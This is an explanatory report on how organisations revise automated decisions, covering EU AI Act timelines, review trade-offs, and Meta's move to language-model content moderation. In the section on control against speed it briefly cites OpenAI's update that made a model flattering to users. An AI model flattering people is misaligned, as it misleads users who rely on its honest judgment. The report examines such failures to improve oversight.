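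The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging. They now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 for the listed purposes, and from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The provider of an older hiring tool may therefore hesitate to improve it, since a significant redesign would make all the duties apply.

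The table compares what an organization can change without a new application or assessment.

| Situation | Allowed without one | Requires one |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device with a change control plan | Changes in the plan, tested as the plan requires | Changes outside it that need an application under the ordinary rules |
| High-risk system in the EU | Changes the first assessment foresaw, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Unforeseen changes that affect compliance or purpose |
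| Other AI systems in the EU | Most changes, under these rules | A new purpose that makes the system high-risk |

### Control against speed

The known incidents don't show how much review is enough. The Grok edit bypassed review, but OpenAI's flattering update and the harmful line in Claude Code's instructions had both gone through testing. Nobody reports the bad changes that reviewers stop, so a list of failures can't show how often review works. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether audit trails change people's behavior.

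A team can still estimate its own trade-off. Suppose a review of the knife decision takes two days, during which the old policy blocks 300 kitchen knives a day. The delay costs 600 blocked listings. Suppose also that one policy change in 20 has a serious flaw, that review catches half of these, and that an uncaught flaw puts 40 daggers a day on sale for the five days it takes the team to notice. On average, the review then prevents

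1/20 × 1/2 × 40 × 5 = 5 daggers

from going on sale. It is worth the delay if the marketplace considers one dagger on sale at least as bad as 120 wrongly blocked kitchen knives. If better monitoring let the team notice within a day, the review would prevent only one dagger, and the same delay would be much harder to justify. These numbers are invented, but they show why fast detection and rollback can replace some advance approval where the harm is small or reversible. A missed stroke is neither, which is a good reason for the FDA to review a device's planned changes first.

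The marketplace can also approve a type of change in advance, as the FDA does. The head of policy might let the policy lead add kitchen tools to the exception at any time, provided that the tests pass, no dagger gets through and each edit changes fewer than 50 verdicts in a sample of 100,000 listings. The lead could then release a correction within the hour. The advance approval should also limit the total number of changed verdicts per month, because 20 edits that each change 40 verdicts can together change 800.

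## How content moderation teams update their policies in practice

Social media platforms have spent years trying to shorten the delay between deciding on a correction and enforcing it. Their content moderation teams, which decide what posts, ads and accounts to allow, have produced the most extensive public record of experts revising automated decisions.

Moderation policies change often, because elections, wars and new slang keep producing cases nobody had planned for. The volume of decisions is large enough to make small effects visible, and users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board, which publishes the reasons for its decisions, received 558,235 appeals that year, according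 to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Much of the public record therefore concerns Meta, which also supplied many of the figures.

### From policy text to retrained classifier

Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2021) describes how a policy change reached the company's automated systems before language models took over some of the work:

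1. Policy staff wrote or revised the rule.
2. Operations teams turned it into detailed guidelines inside the tool that reviewers used.
3. Trainers taught the change to reviewers during the two weeks before enforcement began.
4. Reviewers judged posts by answering a series of guiding questions.
5. Their answers helped train classifiers, which are models that predict whether a new post breaks a rule.

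The last two steps can easily take longer than training the reviewers. Suppose the marketplace used this process for the knife decision, and engineers needed 5,000 kitchen knives labeled under the new rule. If reviewers saw 300 a day, collecting the labels would take 17 days, on top of the two weeks spent training reviewers. Engineers could start retraining the classifier after about a month, and the old one would keep blocking chef's knives until they had finished and tested the new one.

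Experts also wrote supplementary definitions and examples for reviewers. Meta says these made reviewers' decisions more accurate but did not directly contribute to the automated systems. If an expert added an exception to this material, it could affect the classifier only through the decisions of reviewers who followed it.

### An exception that went missing for three years

In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, wrote an exception to its ban on supporting terrorists. The exception let users discuss the prison conditions of people the company had designated as dangerous, such as Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. When Facebook moved to a new review system in 2018, it failed to transfer this guidance.

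Nobody noticed that the exception was missing until 2021, when an Instagram user in the United States urged people to discuss Öcalan's solitary confinement. Software flagged the post, and two moderators in turn found that it broke the rules. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook rediscovered the exception only because the user appealed to the Board. The company restored the post on April 23 but could not determine how many others it had wrongly removed. On August 6, it said the existing guidance would be fully back in place within two weeks, almost four months after it had restored the post.

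The Board recommended removing past errors of this kind from the classifiers' training data. Meta declined, saying the guidance had never been part of the guiding questions. That reply is hard to accept, because a reviewer who doesn't know about an exception will record that a permitted post breaks the rules, and Meta says it trains its classifiers on such answers. Meta did not explain why these wrong answers would have done no harm.

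A second moderator couldn't catch the mistake because neither moderator had the guidance. Users couldn't point it out either, since Facebook had kept the exception secret. The marketplace could guard against this problem by including at least one listing for every exception in its golden set. It could also publish its exceptions, so that the seller of a chef's knife could quote the rule in an appeal.

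### Three ways around the delay

Volunteer moderators on Reddit have long written rules for AutoModerator, a program that can remove or flag posts containing listed words or patterns. Adding a rule requires no labeled data or retraining. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver and colleagues (2019) interviewed moderators and found that the rules saved them time but also caught harmless posts, which people then had to find and restore. Such interviews can show how volunteers maintain rules, but not how often the rules are wrong.

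*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) splits each policy into yes-or-no questions. For a policy that allows only kitchen knives, a model might answer "Does the listing offer a knife?" and "Does it present the knife as a tool for preparing food?" A separate rule would block the listing if the first answer was yes and the second was no. To allow fishing knives as well, the policy lead would add a question and change the rule. Engineers would not have to collect new labeled examples first if the model could already answer the new question from its general training.

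The evidence for this design comes from two private datasets, one of posts labeled for hate speech and one of comments labeled for commercial spam. At 95% precision, Mullick and colleagues' system caught more of the violations than the methods they compared it with. This result doesn't measure how much time policy staff save when a rule changes.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) claimed that GPT-4 could cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. For large volumes of content, engineers can then use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a smaller model.

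Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to enforce its own policies. It said some customers also used GPT-4 for moderation, but it could not name them. The article does not report how long an actual policy change took.

The "hours" figure is believable for rewriting a policy and relabeling examples, because a model can read a new policy and label a few hundred examples far faster than a company can retrain its reviewers. The team still has to approve the change, test for regressions, release it in stages and recheck old decisions. Later policy-as-prompt systems, including those built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also save time on the rewriting and relabeling rather than on these other steps.

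### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside review companies. Experts have a different job under this plan, which is to write the policies, design and train the AI systems, measure the systems' performance, and make the most complex and high-impact decisions themselves. Before a system makes real decisions, staff compare its verdicts with those of the most experienced reviewers. Meta says it will switch to AI-first enforcement only where the new system has consistently done better than the existing ones.

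The company published these early results:

| Area | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | Stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught over twice as many violations as reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports fell by over 80% |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | Views fell by 7% |

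Meta did not publish the test sets or the underlying error rates. Most of these areas also involve fraud, where the difficulty is recognizing disguised content. The results provide little evidence about how reliably the systems apply a newly written exception or how well they handle political speech and satire.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report that several outlets repeated. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also gives half as the current share, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that figure to 2025.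 The figure covers requests for review rather than all moderation decisions, most of which machines already made before this shift, as the Oversight Board (2024) noted.

Meta trained the new models partly on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Those decisions can pass an outdated policy or a missing exception on to the models, and a company with fewer reviewers will produce fewer new decisions to train on. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so its moderation teams face the same problem as the marketplace when the base model changes.

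### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average, and find 10% more violations. Even if both figures are right, an average can hide a group of users for whom the service got worse, such as speakers of less common languages.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 450 | 335 |
| Other languages | 50 | 100 |
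| **Total** | **500** | **435** |

In this invented example, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the smaller languages. Meta says its systems, which used to cover about 80 languages, now cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. For every 100 billion pieces of content, that could mean up to 100 million wrong removals, although the true number may be far lower. Because the percentage is based on all content, including posts nobody considered removing, it doesn't show what share of removals were mistaken, which is what a user whose post was removed would want to know. The figure also covers late 2025, before most of the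 announced changes.

Changes to the review process can also affect the measurement. In the same report, the measured share of nudity and sexual content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labeled the samples. Meta plans to use AI for this kind of measurement in future. People will still need to label some of the sample independently, in case the measuring model makes the same mistakes as the model that removes posts.

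### Complaints from users and staff

Evidence from outside the company is less favorable but also less systematic. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed in March 2026 after Meta flagged the accounts for deletion. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, cites The New York Times for this case and reports that over 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new models, though they do suggest that the appeals process failed.

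It isn't clear whether people or AI decide such appeals. Meta's March statement says that people make the final decision when users appeal against losing an account, whereas Constantin writes that Meta gave AI more power over appeals. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments when it reviewed an account ban in 2026. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many commenters believed no person had looked at their case, even on appeal, though users can't observe this directly. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the Board upheld the ban but recommended a dashboard showing users what role AI plays in moderating their posts.

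On November 25, 2026, The Guardian published criticism from Meta employees. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Some teams had lost half their staff. One employee tried to raise an issue with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Even people who knew someone at the company struggled to reach anyone who could fix a difficult case.

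Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone and called claims of political bias baseless. It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count depends on which cases people report to the group, and more people may have reported them as the subject drew attention. It also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, or whether a language model made the decisions.

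The employees and the company could both be right. A model can make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining ones affect political speech in smaller languages, and staff cuts can make those mistakes harder to reverse. Results broken down by language and policy area would help settle this. The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for something similar in March. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones and regularly audit actual performance.

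### Whether a new policy reaches users

In a few cases, the Oversight Board has tried to measure whether a change in Meta's written policy altered what its systems remove.

Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, because it assumed this was always praise. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 widely viewed posts. The number of such posts per day rose by 19.5%.

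Meta stopped treating the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat, because protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei". Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

Both increases suggest that the new rules took effect, but news events also affect how often people use these words. The marketplace would have the same problem if it judged the knife decision by counting kitchen knives on sale. If knives rose by 20% in December and cutting boards by 18%, most of the rise in knives would be due to Christmas shopping. Counting posts also can't show whether the systems now leave up some real praise of terrorists, so somebody has to label a sample of posts under the new rule to find out.

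Sometimes the policy is fine and only the software needs to change. In 2021 the Board found that Meta's systems were mistakenly removing breast cancer awareness posts with text on the image. The systems couldn't read that text, so Meta added a new classifier. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent human reviewers 1,000 more posts that would otherwise have been removed.

Users can also explain in an appeal why a decision was wrong. On the Board's advice, Meta let users explain their posts when they appealed, for example as satire or as a condemnation of hate speech. In February 2024, 80% of those appealing hateful conduct removals did so. These users have an interest in the outcome, but reviewers can use their explanations to see which exception to check. After the Colombian cartoon case, Meta also introduced a way to spot sudden spikes in wrongly banned content sooner.

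Many other recommendations have not yet reached users, and Meta evidently takes much longer to carry out a correction than to agree to it. The Board's five-year review says that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations, but the Board's annual report counted recommendations in progress and those Meta says it already follows to reach 74%. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 43 recommendations on policy, of which 6 were complete and 34 were in progress. Of the 30 on enforcement, 7 were complete.

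### What communities lose when a model applies their rules

A faster process may also weaken the expertise it depends on. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself as well as to sort posts. Volunteer moderators learn what a rule means by applying it, discussing borderline posts and hearing appeals, and they use what they learn to revise the rule. If a model applies the rule instead, they get less of this practice, and their later revisions may be worse.

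Neumann and colleagues expect secrecy to add to the problem. Some moderators may hide their prompt so that users can't find ways around it, which also keeps members from seeing the exact rules that govern them. Moderators may also reword the rules to suit the model, as Palla and colleagues feared policy staff would. And because the model developer's instructions take priority over a community's prompt, an instruction the community never saw may override a rule that looks absolute.

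One position paper concludes that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. It also predicts a loss of human expertise, but reports no experiments. Volunteers who used AutoModerator kept finding errors and rewriting its rules after it had taken over much of the removal, which suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. But they could read those rules and see which one had matched, which is harder with a language model's prompt.

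A platform with hundreds of billions of posts per quarter can't have people review every post, but it could conceivably have them review every appeal, though this would be expensive. At one minute each, 7 million appeals would take about 117,000 hours, or a month's work for almost 800 people. At a marketplace with 50 appeals a day, the policy lead could read them all, which would also keep the lead familiar with what sellers are offering.

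### From verdicts to open-ended text

Moderation systems mostly choose from a short list of verdicts, such as allow, remove or send to a reviewer. This makes revision easier to manage, because a team can run two versions on the same posts and count the verdicts that changed. It can also relabel old cases when the policy changes, as CaseLaw's moderators did.

A clinical note has no such list. Good notes about the same patient can have almost no sentences in common, and a small difference in wording can change a drug's dose. Comparing the old and new versions therefore produces thousands of differences, most of them harmless, and a doctor has to decide which ones matter. An expert may also correct just one sentence in a note that is otherwise right.

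The moderation methods carry over best to specific decisions within the text a model writes. A customer service reply may contain a yes-or-no decision on a refund, which a team can extract, test and override as it would a moderation verdict. A hospital can check whether a note mentions each recorded allergy, and a law firm can check whether a contract summary includes the termination date. An expert still needs to read the text to judge its tone, emphasis and quality of argument.

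Appeals are less useful in medicine and law. A seller knows when a marketplace has blocked a listing, but a patient may never learn that a note left out a symptom, and a client may not discover a missed clause until there is a dispute. Moderation has the same problem with harmful posts that stay up. Hospitals and law firms will therefore have to rely more on experts who check samples against the original records.

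Domain experts also have less freedom than content moderation teams to define the right answer. A platform can decide that a slogan is acceptable, which makes removing it a mistake, but a doctor can't make a drug combination safe by rewriting a policy, and a lawyer can't change what a statute requires. Their golden sets can be wrong even when every expert agrees, and new evidence or a court ruling may overturn them.

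Small organizations will also struggle to measure an improvement like the one Meta reports. If people make mistakes in 5% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes would lower the rate to 4.35%. A team would need to review about 16,500 cases for each rate to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from random variation. Few clinics could do that, and they can learn more from reading each serious error closely and testing the cases that a particular change should affect.
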